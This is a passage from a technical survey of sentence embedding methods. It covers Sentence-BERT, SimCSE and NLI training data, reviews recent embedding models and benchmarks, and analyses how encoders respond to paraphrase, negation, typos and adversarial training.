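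The transformer version was more accurate than the averaging version, scoring 81.4% compared with 74.5% on the film reviews in MR. It also needed few labelled examples. A classifier trained on its vectors reached 84.9% with 1,000 training examples from SST and 85.4% with all 67,349. A classifier that started from word vectors improved from 66.3% to 80.2% with the same increase in training data.

### Sentence-BERT

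BERT normally processes both sentences of a pair together, which makes large searches impractical. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take BERT about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Encoding each sentence separately reduces this to about five seconds.

People had already tried to get sentence vectors from BERT by averaging its outputs, but these vectors were worse than averaged GloVe vectors when compared by cosine. Reimers and Gurevych therefore trained BERT on AllNLI in almost the same way as InferSent. One BERT network encodes each sentence separately, and the mean of its output vectors becomes $u$ or $v$. The classifier is a single linear layer with a softmax:

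$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W\,[\,u,\; v,\; |u-v|\,]\bigr).$$

This classifier omits InferSent's product feature and hidden layer. Training took one pass through the data and less than 20 minutes. After training, the classifier is no longer needed because programs compare the sentence vectors by cosine similarity.

The table gives the rank correlation between cosines and human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100. None of these encoders trained on similarity ratings.

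| Test set | GloVe average | BERT average | InferSent | USE | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 55.1 | 38.8 | 52.9 | 64.5 | 71.0 |
| STS13 | 70.7 | 58.0 | 66.8 | 67.8 | 76.5 |
| STS14 | 59.7 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| STS15 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 79.1 |
| STS16 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| STSB | 58.0 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| SICK-R | 53.8 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
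| **Average** | 61.3 | 54.8 | 65.0 | 71.2 | 74.9 |

Trained on the same sentence pairs, Sentence-BERT beats InferSent on all seven evaluation sets, by 9.9 points on average. Pretraining and the transformer probably account for most of the gain, since the objective hardly changed.

InferSent led the GloVe average on STS14 by 0.16 in the 2017 results, but here it leads by only 2.4 points, or 0.024 on the same scale. Different scoring may partly explain the smaller lead. Each yearly set combines several sources, such as headlines and forum posts. Conneau and colleagues computed a Pearson correlation for each source and averaged them, whereas Reimers and Gurevych pooled all the pairs and correlated ranks. *SimCSE* lists many such differences between papers, so similarity scores from different papers are often not comparable.

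The gap between raw BERT and Sentence-BERT also overstates how much the model learns from the inference labels. Whitening, which uses no labels, removes correlations between dimensions and gives them equal variance. In the SimCSE experiments, it raised the score of averaged BERT vectors from 56.7 to 66.3 and that of Sentence-BERT from 74.9 to 77.0, which narrowed the gap from 18 points to 11. Normalisation had likewise removed much of InferSent's lead over GloVe.

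### Which parts of the old design still mattered

Reimers and Gurevych tested the pooling and the matching features separately, training each version with ten random seeds. The scores below are rank correlations on the STSB development set.

| Features given to the classifier | Correlation |
|---|---|
| $u, v$ | 66.0 |
| $\lvert u-v\rvert$ | 69.8 |
| $u*v$ | 70.5 |
| $u, v, u*v$ | 77.4 |
| $\lvert u-v\rvert, u*v$ | 78.4 |
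| $u, v, \lvert u-v\rvert, u*v$ | 80.4 |
| $u, v, \lvert u-v\rvert$ | 80.8 |

The absolute difference matters most, raising the correlation by 14.7 points when added to $u$ and $v$. Adding the product as well lowers the correlation slightly. The low score for $u$ and $v$ alone makes sense, because a linear classifier can't compare the sentences with those features. Each label's score is a number from the premise plus a number from the hypothesis, so "There are animals outdoors" shifts the odds of entailment by the same amount whatever the premise is. The classifier can therefore learn clues in the hypothesis but not whether the hypothesis follows from the premise.

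Max pooling had helped the BiLSTM but lost its advantage in the transformer. With inference training, mean pooling scored 80.8, the output at a marker placed before the sentence scored 79.8, and max pooling scored 79.1. The ranking was similar when Reimers and Gurevych trained directly on similarity ratings, but max pooling fell far behind, scoring 69.9 compared with 87.4 for mean pooling. They don't explain the difference.

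### Contradictions as hard negatives

SimCSE kept the inference pairs but gave up on predicting labels. Its supervised version takes a premise, a hypothesis that follows from it (the positive) and a hypothesis that contradicts it (the hard negative). Training then makes the premise more similar to its positive than to any other sentence in the batch. For a batch of $N$ such triples with vectors $h_i$, $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$, the loss for premise $i$ is

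$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j^+)/\tau} + e^{\cos(h_i,\,h_j^-)/\tau}\right)} .$$

This is the same cross-entropy as before, except that the classes are now the sentences in the batch. The other premises' hypotheses serve as further negatives and need no extra encoding. SimCSE used a batch size of 512, which gives each premise one positive and 1,023 negatives.

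The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. For example, the premise might be "Two dogs are running through a field", with only three sentences in the batch to compare it with. The shares are the softmax probabilities.

| Sentence | Role | Cosine with premise | Share, $\tau = 0.05$ | Share, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | positive | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.398 |
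| The pets are sitting on a couch. | hard negative | 0.6 | 0.119 | 0.360 |
| A man is singing. | from another triple | 0.2 | 0.00004 | 0.242 |

The loss is $-\log 0.881 = 0.127$ at the lower temperature and 0.921 at the higher one. Its gradient with respect to a negative's cosine is that negative's share divided by $\tau$. The loss therefore pushes the couch sentence away from the premise about 3,000 times as strongly as the one about the singing man at $\tau = 0.05$, but only 1.5 times as strongly at $\tau = 1$.

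A temperature of 1 also works poorly with a full batch. Even if the positive had a cosine of 1 and all 1,023 negatives had −1, the positive would get only 0.7% of the softmax probability, so better vectors barely reduce the loss. On STSB's development data, the correlation was 86.2 with a temperature of 0.05, 82.0 with 0.1 and 64.0 with 1.

### The gain from the labels

SimCSE also has an unsupervised version, which makes it possible to measure what the inference pairs add. It encodes each Wikipedia sentence twice and uses the two vectors as a positive pair. The vectors differ slightly because dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The other sentences in the batch are the negatives.

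These are average correlations over the same seven similarity sets. RoBERTa is a BERT-style model with improved pretraining.

| Pretrained network | Sentence-BERT method | SimCSE, unsupervised | SimCSE, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 74.9 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.2 | 76.6 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.7 | 78.9 | 83.8 |

Training on the inference pairs adds about five points with each network. But even the unsupervised version, which uses no inference data but has a loss suited to this kind of test, beats Sentence-BERT, which was trained on the inference labels with the 2017 objective.

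The SimCSE experiments also show which pairs help. The next table lists different choices of positive pair, again with scores on STSB's development data.

| Positive pairs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment, with contradictions as hard negatives | 86.2 |
| Entailment | 84.9 |
| Neutral | 82.9 |
| The same sentence twice (unsupervised) | 82.5 |
| All three inference labels together | 81.9 |
| Duplicate questions from Quora | 81.8 |
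| Two captions of the same photograph | 81.4 |
| Contradiction | 77.6 |

Even contradictory pairs work to some extent as positives, presumably because both sentences usually concern the same people or objects. Entailed pairs score two points higher than neutral ones, and adding hard negatives raises the score by another 1.3. When each source was cut to 134,000 pairs, entailed pairs still scored highest, at 84.1, compared with 81.8 for Quora pairs.

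STSB and SNLI both contain image captions, which could favour the inference data, but familiar subject matter can't be the whole explanation because the caption pairs come from the same collection as SNLI's premises and did worse than entailed pairs. SimCSE's developers also chose their settings and kept the best checkpoint using the same development data, so small differences are less reliable than they look.

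### Why this loss suits the cosine

The pair-classification loss does not use the cosine, so the classifier can predict well from vectors whose cosines are misleading. In the toy example from InferSent's objective, the premise vector (0.8, 0.1) and the entailed hypothesis vector (0.5, 0.6) had a cosine of 0.73. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability of entailment from 0.54 to 0.65 but lowers the cosine to 0.71. The step makes the direction of entailment easier to detect by moving the vectors apart in the second dimension.

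SimCSE's loss depends only on cosines, so training can lower it only by changing them. BERT's raw vectors crowd into a narrow cone, which gives even unrelated sentences high cosines. In SimCSE, the negatives in every batch push unrelated sentences apart, while the positives keep sentences with related meanings close. Whitening also spreads the vectors out, but it has no positives, and in the SimCSE analysis it moved related sentences further apart.

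The new loss compares sentences by cosine similarity, which is symmetric, so it can't represent that "dogs in a field" entails "animals outdoors" but not the reverse. The final SimCSE recipe also discards the neutral hypotheses, because using them as additional hard negatives lowered the correlation from 86.2 to 85.3.

In-batch negatives can also be wrong. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to be general, so "There are animals outdoors" may follow from several premises in a batch of 512, yet the loss treats it as a negative for all but one of them. Newer models reduce this problem. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ignores an in-batch negative if its similarity exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1.

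### Inference pairs in current embedding models

Developers now usually call such systems embedding models, and many build them from large language models. Qwen3 Embedding, from Alibaba, is one of the few recent leaders whose report names its inference data. Its training has two main stages:

1. The model learns from about 150 million synthetic text pairs, which cover search, translation, similarity and classification. For the search pairs, a language model wrote queries to match existing documents.
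2. It then learns from about 7 million labelled examples and 12 million of the better synthetic pairs. "NLI" appears in the list of labelled sources, along with MS MARCO, HotpotQA and other datasets for search and question answering.

Finally, the developers merge several saved versions of the model.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of inference data in the second stage, but the sizes of SNLI and MultiNLI set a rough limit. Using all 942,000 training pairs would make the share 5%, and using one example for each of the 314,000 entailed pairs would make it 1.7%. It could be higher if "NLI" includes datasets in other languages.

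Their ablations don't settle how much those pairs matter. The table shows average scores for the smallest model on two benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Multilingual | English |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 64.3 | 70.7 |
| No merging | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| No synthetic data | 61.2 | 65.6 |
| Synthetic data only | 58.5 | 60.6 |

The second stage and the merging together add 5.8 points on the multilingual benchmark and 10.1 on the English one. Inference pairs may account for some of this gain, but no version leaves out only those pairs.

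Google's reports give less detail about datasets. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data by task and modality. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) lists question answering, sentence similarity, code retrieval and web search for the first training stage, which covers about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One pass through AllNLI would be roughly a ten-thousandth of that. Inference pairs could be part of the "sentence similarity" data in either model, but the descriptions are too general to confirm it.

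Inference data can also influence a model indirectly, through another model that it learns from. EmbeddingGemma 2 learns partly by reproducing the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) learns in a similar way from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, whose listed training data includes NLI. The Jina model's vectors may therefore reflect inference pairs even if its own training data contains none.

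The pairs are more prominent in smaller, more specialised projects. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) used SNLI and MultiNLI as the English source for cross-lingual training data in African languages. It added 15 hard negatives per query, which were incorrect matches that another embedding model had ranked as similar. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) adapted biomedical encoders with 72,034 triples from eight public datasets, including AllNLI. Both used the data in a contrastive loss rather than to train a three-way classifier.

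Some developers keep the format but replace human annotators with language models. *Improving Sentence Embeddings with Automatic Generation of Training Data Using Few-shot Examples* (2024) had a language model write hypotheses for given premises. This makes it easy to produce triples in any domain or language, but Proebsting and Poliak found that hypotheses from language models can have stronger wording patterns tied to their labels than those from crowd workers.

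### Scores on MTEB and its successor

Muennighoff and colleagues tested more than 30 models on MTEB in 2022 and found that none was best on every task. *MMTEB*, the 2025 successor, has over 500 tasks in more than 250 languages. Model reports usually give averages over its multilingual set of 131 tasks or its revised English set of 41.

| Model | Released | Multilingual | English |
|---|---|---|---|
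| Gemini Embedding | March 2025 | 68.4 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | June 2025 | 64.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | June 2025 | 70.6 | 75.2 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | February 2026 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | May 2026 | 69.9 | not reported |

Shanbhogue and colleagues call their multilingual result state of the art, but their comparison leaves out Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which had scored higher eleven months earlier. Gemini Embedding 2 does lead on the code benchmark, 84.0 to 80.7, and unlike Qwen3 it also handles images, audio and video. The table records published scores and doesn't establish which model leads in December 2026.

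The old similarity tests now make up a small part of the evaluation. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) uses 37 English tasks from MTEB, of which nine measure similarity. The nine include SICK-R, STSB and STS12 to STS15, where inference training had its clearest successes. Ten other tasks test search, in which the model has to find a document relevant to a short query. SNLI has no pairs of queries and documents, since its premises and hypotheses are single sentences about one scene.

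### Is inference still a special source of sentence vectors?

Conneau and colleagues had hoped that training on inference would produce features useful for any task. This training did improve BERT's results on transfer tests. Averaged BERT vectors had a mean score of 84.9% on seven SentEval tasks, compared with 87.4% for Sentence-BERT. Unsupervised SimCSE reached 85.8%, so some of the gain was possible without labels. Supervised SimCSE scored 86.5%, below Sentence-BERT, although it did far better on similarity tasks. When both methods used RoBERTa-base, supervised SimCSE was slightly ahead, at 88.1% to 87.8%.

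The benefit was uneven, as it had been for InferSent. Sentence-BERT improved on averaged BERT vectors by 5.0 points on the film reviews in MR and by 4.6 on SST. But on classifying question types it scored 89.6%, and supervised SimCSE 88.4%, compared with 92.8% for averaged BERT vectors. Inference training therefore seems to have made some information in BERT's vectors harder for a linear classifier to use. This fits the earlier concern about over-specialisation, but inference data can't be the only cause, because unsupervised SimCSE, which was trained without it, also scored lower, at 89.8%.

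Inference training doesn't guarantee a good measure of similarity either. Reimers and Gurevych tested InferSent on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments count as similar only if they make similar claims for similar reasons. InferSent's cosine similarities had a correlation of 26.6 with human ratings, compared with 34.0 for averaged GloVe vectors and 42.9 for a simple method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

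In the same paper, Reimers and Gurevych trained four encoders on STSB's similarity ratings, with and without first training them on natural language inference. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of removing the inference training.

| Encoder | Ratings only | Inference pairs, then ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, base | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| Sentence-BERT, large | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa version, base | 84.9 | 84.8 |
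| RoBERTa version, large | 85.0 | 86.2 |

The training set had only 5,749 rated pairs, and adding the inference data raised scores by less than a point on average. BERT models that took both sentences together gained more, with increases of 4.0 points for the base model and 3.1 for the large one. These models compare the two sentences directly, which is closer to the task the inference labels were made for.

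The narrower claim, that entailed pairs with matching contradictions are unusually good training data for similarity, has held up better. SimCSE's comparison of equal-sized training sets supports it directly. For general-purpose vectors, the best-documented recent model was trained first on 150 million other pairs, then on a mix in which inference data was one source among many. Its developers evidently thought the inference pairs worth including, but the published results don't show how the model would perform without them.

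## How later encoders respond to paraphrase, noise and negation

A program that deletes duplicate sentences or reuses stored answers often compares sentences using only the cosine between their vectors, without a classifier. If a small edit leaves the cosine high, the program treats the sentences as equivalent, even if the edit added the word "not".

### Two requirements that can conflict

A robust encoder must keep a sentence's vector the same under harmless rewording and change it when the meaning changes, but training for the first can undo the second. Suppose a toy encoder has three dimensions, for topic, wording and negation. It gives a sentence the vector (4, 1, 2), a paraphrase (4, −1, 2) and the negated sentence (4, 1, −2). Training then shrinks some of the dimensions to a quarter of their size.

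| Dimensions shrunk | Original sentence | Cosine with paraphrase | Cosine with negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| wording and negation | (4, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| wording only | (4, 0.25, 2) | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Testing with paraphrases alone cannot distinguish the last two encoders, even though one of them, after training, places the negated sentence closer to the original than it placed the paraphrase before training.

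Encoders can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual encoder, and a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

### Paraphrases written at test time

Frank and Afli (2025) used the language model Gemma 3 27B to paraphrase existing test texts during evaluation in *PTEB*, a benchmark that preceded their HTEB. They kept the original answers and ran each test with six random seeds. Fresh paraphrases make it harder for an encoder to benefit from having seen the test data in training.

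This only works if the paraphrases keep the meaning. Gemma, whose similarity ratings had correlated at 0.83 with people's, also judged the paraphrases and gave the English ones an average of 4.26 out of 5. Three other language models gave them averages between 4.22 and 4.68. People checked only paraphrases in other languages, rating 50 pairs in each of eight languages. Their overall average was 4.05, and the averages ranged from 3.34 for Hausa to 4.43 for Arabic.

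The table shows how much the scores of five encoders changed on average on seven types of English task.

| Task | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Classification | −5.8 |
| Sentence similarity | −3.9 |
| Summarisation | −3.6 |
| Clustering | −3.1 |
| Retrieval | −1.3 |
| Reranking | −1.2 |
| Pair classification | −0.6 |
| **Average** | −2.7 |

Smaller encoders did not lose disproportionately more points. On the similarity tasks, the Qwen3 encoder with 0.6 billion parameters lost 4.2 points, the 4-billion version lost 5.5 and the 8-billion version lost 5.0. The largest still had the highest score.

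Training on inference data does not prevent these losses. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, which was trained partly on inference pairs, lost 3.6 points over the seven task types, and all-mpnet-base-v2 lost 3.0. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) describes that second encoder's training data as a billion sentence pairs, including NLI data.

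Frank and Afli suspect that encoders have become too closely fitted to the standard benchmarks, partly because scores fell by only 1.2 points on datasets covering 25 languages. But those datasets and some of the encoders were different, so the comparison is weak. Some of the loss may also come from paraphrases that slightly change the meaning, because the original human rating then no longer fits and even a perfect encoder would lose points. In a smaller test, paraphrasing models that changed more of the words tended to cause larger drops.

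An encoder that gave every text the same vector would show no drift, but it would do poorly on PTEB. However, PTEB does not separately test small edits that reverse the meaning.

### Typos, synonyms and shuffled words

In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) ran earlier noise tests on two transformer sentence encoders, based on MPNet and DistilRoBERTa. They fine-tuned each for classification, then altered the test texts by adding neighbouring-key typos, replacing words with synonyms, or shuffling all the words.

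| Dataset | Unaltered | Typos | Synonyms | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, question types | 96.6 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 76.8 |
| Emotion, tweets | 93.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |
| BBC News, topics | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| IMDB, film reviews | 93.8 | 91.1 | 93.2 | 85.5 |

The largest drop in accuracy for either encoder was 21 points, for DistilRoBERTa on shuffled questions, although the abstract reports drops of up to 15 percent. Accuracy on the long news articles hardly fell, presumably because many words still indicated the topic.

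Chavan and colleagues count the lower accuracy on shuffled text as a lack of robustness. They also criticise the vectors for staying close to the originals, with average cosines from 0.72 to 0.98. These two criticisms conflict. In their example, shuffling turns a fox that jumps over a dog into a dog that jumps over a fox. The vector should change, because the sentence now describes a different event, though a topic classifier can still reasonably give both versions the same label. Shuffled text is therefore a poor test of whether vectors stay stable when the meaning is unchanged.

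The cosines may be weak evidence about general sentence vectors. On every dataset except IMDB, the average cosine is within about 0.03 of the share of texts that kept their predicted label. Fine-tuning probably pulled texts with the same label together, so the cosine mostly reflected whether the label had changed.

The vectors contain information about word order. A small neural network could detect from a vector whether the words had been shuffled, with about 90% accuracy on the questions and over 99% on the news articles. InferSent's 57.3% on swapped words is not comparable, because swapping two neighbouring words leaves much less evidence than shuffling the whole text.

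### Adding an article or a "not"

A fair comparison between harmless and harmful edits should change the same amount of text. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) inserted one word at a random position in a sentence, either an article such as "the" (harmless) or "not" (harmful). They did the same in Dutch, with up to three altered sentences of each kind per original.

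They then computed the cosine between each altered sentence and its original, and drew one smoothed curve for the articles and one for "not". These are the concept separation curves. With a good encoder, the article curve lies close to 1 and the "not" curve lies further to the left. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the heights of the two curves at cosine $i$, each scaled to add up to 1, their overlap is

$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i),$$

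which is 0 for curves that never meet and 1 for identical curves.

| Encoder | Dutch job skills | Short Dutch web text | Short English web text | English survey questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch BERT) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| TF-IDF (weighted word counts) | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| fastText, English | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
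| MPNET | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

GroNLP separates the edits best in Dutch and LaBSE in English. MPNET and another transformer, RobBERTa, hardly separate them. RobBERTa's overlap is at least 0.94 on every dataset.

An encoder can have low overlap without understanding negation. TF-IDF only counts words and gives rare ones more weight, yet it comes second on the survey questions. "Not" is probably rarer than the articles in these texts, so adding it changes the vector more. A better control would insert a word that is about as rare as "not" but barely changes the meaning. The overlap also doesn't show which insertion moved the vectors further. Dutch fastText vectors for the job skills moved further for an article than for "not", although "not" should move them further. Inserting "not" at a random position also often produces bad grammar instead of a clear negation.

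The MPNET result looks suspicious. Its curves have a second peak near a cosine of −1, so adding a single article sometimes nearly reversed the vector. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the encoder reacts to the position of words, like a hashing algorithm. But Truong and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.81 between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" with all-mpnet-base-v2. Keuren and colleagues do not say which version of MPNET they used, so a different model or a processing error may explain the peak.

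### Negated copies against paraphrases

A more direct test checks whether an encoder places a sentence closer to its paraphrase or to its negation. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) took pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, such as "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and used a program to negate the first sentence. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer than the paraphrase to the original sentence, and the ninth gave both a cosine similarity of 0.95.

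The encoders did better across all such pairs than in this example. Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a harder test in which the encoder must pick the paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms. For example, "the door is not closed" means the same as "the door is open", although only the first sentence contains a negation.

| Encoder | Paraphrase or negated copy (chance 50%) | SemAntoNeg (chance 33.3%) |
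|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 71.5 | 31.3 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 79.3 | 47.1 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| multilingual-e5 | 76.4 | 68.9 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 83.6 | 65.8 |

The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 was trained on inference pairs among a billion others, but it evidently did not learn to handle negation. Size alone does not solve the problem either. Of three encoders built from large language models, one with 7 billion parameters scored 81.8% on SemAntoNeg, but another of about the same size scored only 58.5%.

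Word overlap confounds these tests, as Frias (2026) points out in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. Negating a sentence usually keeps most of its words, while a paraphrase replaces many of them. Frias measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined. It averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for complete rewordings, so an encoder that only tracks shared words will score the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase.

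To separate the effect of reversed meaning from that of changed wording, Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high word overlap. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random paraphrase has a higher cosine than a random reversal, with 0.5 as chance. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90. When the reversals shared many words and the paraphrases few, no encoder scored above 0.04. With only ten pairs of each kind per task, the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is too large to be due to sampling error. Reversing a sentence's meaning does lower the cosine in the best encoders, but changing its wording can easily lower it more. This is a problem for anyone using cosines on ordinary text, where negations share many words with the original and paraphrases few.

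### Roles and numbers

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to other changes of meaning. Its program turns a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, edits the graph, and generates a new sentence from it. Swapping two roles turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The encoder should place the original closer to the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" than to the swapped sentence, even though the paraphrase shares fewer of its words. Other edits negate a statement, replace a word with its opposite or a more general term, or remove a detail.

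They made 13,193 test items this way, and two people who checked 200 of them agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of cases. However, the program kept an edited sentence only if an inference model was over 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Inference models have often mistaken role swaps for entailment, so this filter may have removed some of the most useful examples.

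Recent encoders still have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. It tested whether encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question. Thirteen encoders averaged 54%, where chance is 50%. Unsupervised SimCSE, which uses no inference pairs, was near chance. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which does use them, ranged from 51% to 71% depending on how the numbers were written, but its size and other training data could explain the difference.

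An encoder could score low here even if its vectors record each number exactly, because it must also place "over 15%" closer to 20% than to 5%, which requires comparing quantities.

### Training vectors to stay still

Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024), in *RobustSentEmbed*, trained encoders to resist small changes by attacking the vectors during training. Their method builds on unsupervised SimCSE, which learns to match two vectors of the same sentence, $z$ and $z^+$. RobustSentEmbed also searches for a small shift $\delta$ that makes this task as hard as possible:

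$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L_{\text{con}}(z+\delta,\; z^+).$$

Here $L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the shift. The search takes several steps in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts the shift back whenever it exceeds the limit. It combines two versions of this search, one using the gradient and the other only the signs of its entries. A similar search shifts the vectors of individual words. Training then treats $z+\delta$ as another match for the sentence:

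$$L = L_{\text{con}}\bigl(z, \{z^+, z+\delta\}\bigr) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{con}}(z+\delta, z^+) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{words}}.$$

For the last term, a second network uses the sentence vector to detect which words were replaced in an altered copy of the sentence. This makes the encoder less likely to discard details.

The shifts need not correspond to any real sentence, which makes the search fast. But many encoders place a sentence and its negation very close together. If the permitted region around a sentence's vector includes the vector of its negation, training could teach the encoder to ignore the difference between the two.

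Rafiei Asl and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder on seven classification and inference tasks and attacked the classifiers. BERTAttack, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, succeeded against their classifiers 38.81% of the time on average, and against a classifier based on SimCSE 75.51% of the time. On SNLI the rates were 38.6% and 74.4%. These figures measure classifier robustness, though, and some of the replacements may have changed the correct label.

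They also attacked similarity scores, which tests the vectors more directly. BERTAttack succeeded 12.8% of the time against their encoder, compared with 32.2% against SimCSE. The introduction gives a starting rate of 71.86%, but the results table does not support that number. On ordinary similarity data, the average correlation rose from 76.1 to 77.9, so the encoder did not become stable by making all vectors alike. The published experiments include no separate test of negations, swapped roles or other small edits that change the meaning.

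*CDAE* leaves BERT's weights fixed and trains a small network on top, which compresses each averaged 768-number vector to 128 numbers. The network is trained on SNLI premises without their labels. For each premise, a program replaces, deletes or masks 70% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. One loss pulls the compressed vectors of the original and altered premises together and pushes those of other premises away. A second loss trains a decoder to recover the original BERT vector from either version.

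The method keeps vectors stable even under extreme changes. These are the approximate average cosines after a change to 90% of those words.

| Change | CDAE | SimCSE | BERT average | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Words masked | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

A higher number is not clearly better here. A caption without 90% of its content words has lost most of its meaning, so the large change in Sentence-BERT's embedding may be the more sensible response. The paper acknowledges that strong changes may alter the meaning. Because cosines from different encoders are hard to compare, it also includes a retrieval test with 3,000 sentences. After deletion, CDAE found the original 47% of the time, compared with about 13% for SimCSE. This is an advantage for recovering damaged text, but the test does not measure how well an encoder judges whether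 two sentences mean the same thing.

CDAE's training might make negation harder to detect. Part-of-speech taggers usually class "not" as an adverb, so unless the code makes an exception, training can delete it and require the encoder to treat the two sentences as equivalent. Few of the captions used as SNLI premises are negated, which would limit the damage. The paper tests neither changes of meaning nor performance on downstream tasks.

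### Training vectors to react

Truong and colleagues trained for sensitivity to negation. They took about 31,000 sentences from SNLI, MultiNLI and three other sources, and had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each. "I will probably go to school" is a hedged version of "I will go to school". They grouped each original with every combination of one hedged and one negated version, giving 248,000 triples. A contrastive loss then pulls the original towards the hedged version and away from the negated one.

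Supervised SimCSE uses contradictions from SNLI and MultiNLI as hard negatives, but many of them share few words with the premise, so an encoder can learn to separate the two sentences without using negation. Adding negations that differ from the original sentence by only a few words makes this shortcut less useful.

After this training, the cosine similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the similarity between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The next table compares all-mpnet-base-v2 before and after the training. NevIR pairs two documents with two queries that have opposite requirements. Each query matches a different document, and the encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries.

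| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR (chance 25%) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |

An encoder that ranks the same document first for both queries always fails the NevIR item, so scores can fall far below chance. The improvement is large, but performance on retrieval and clustering also drops sharply, because in those tasks a negated sentence is often still on the right topic.

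Cao's alternative leaves the encoder unchanged and gives some dimensions more weight. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is easy to calculate how much each dimension $k$ favours the paraphrase over the negation. With $\bar v_k$ as the average over training examples, scaled so that the largest is 1, the weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a\bar v_j}}.$$

In the toy encoder from the start of this section, the averages are 0 for topic, −0.25 for wording and 1 for negation. Setting $a = 1$ raises the paraphrase's cosine from 0.90 to 0.97 and lowers the negation's from 0.62 to −0.28. But it also raises the cosine of a sentence with the opposite topic value, (−4, 1, 2), from −0.52 to 0.31, above the negation's. Cao therefore uses the weights only on tasks that depend on negation and keeps the original vectors for everything else.

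Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders on the remaining examples from 59.2% to 73.7%. The encoders' vectors must have contained information about negation that the ordinary cosine underused. Weights learned from simple negated sentences raised accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points, so much of the larger gain probably depends on training with the same kind of example as in the test.
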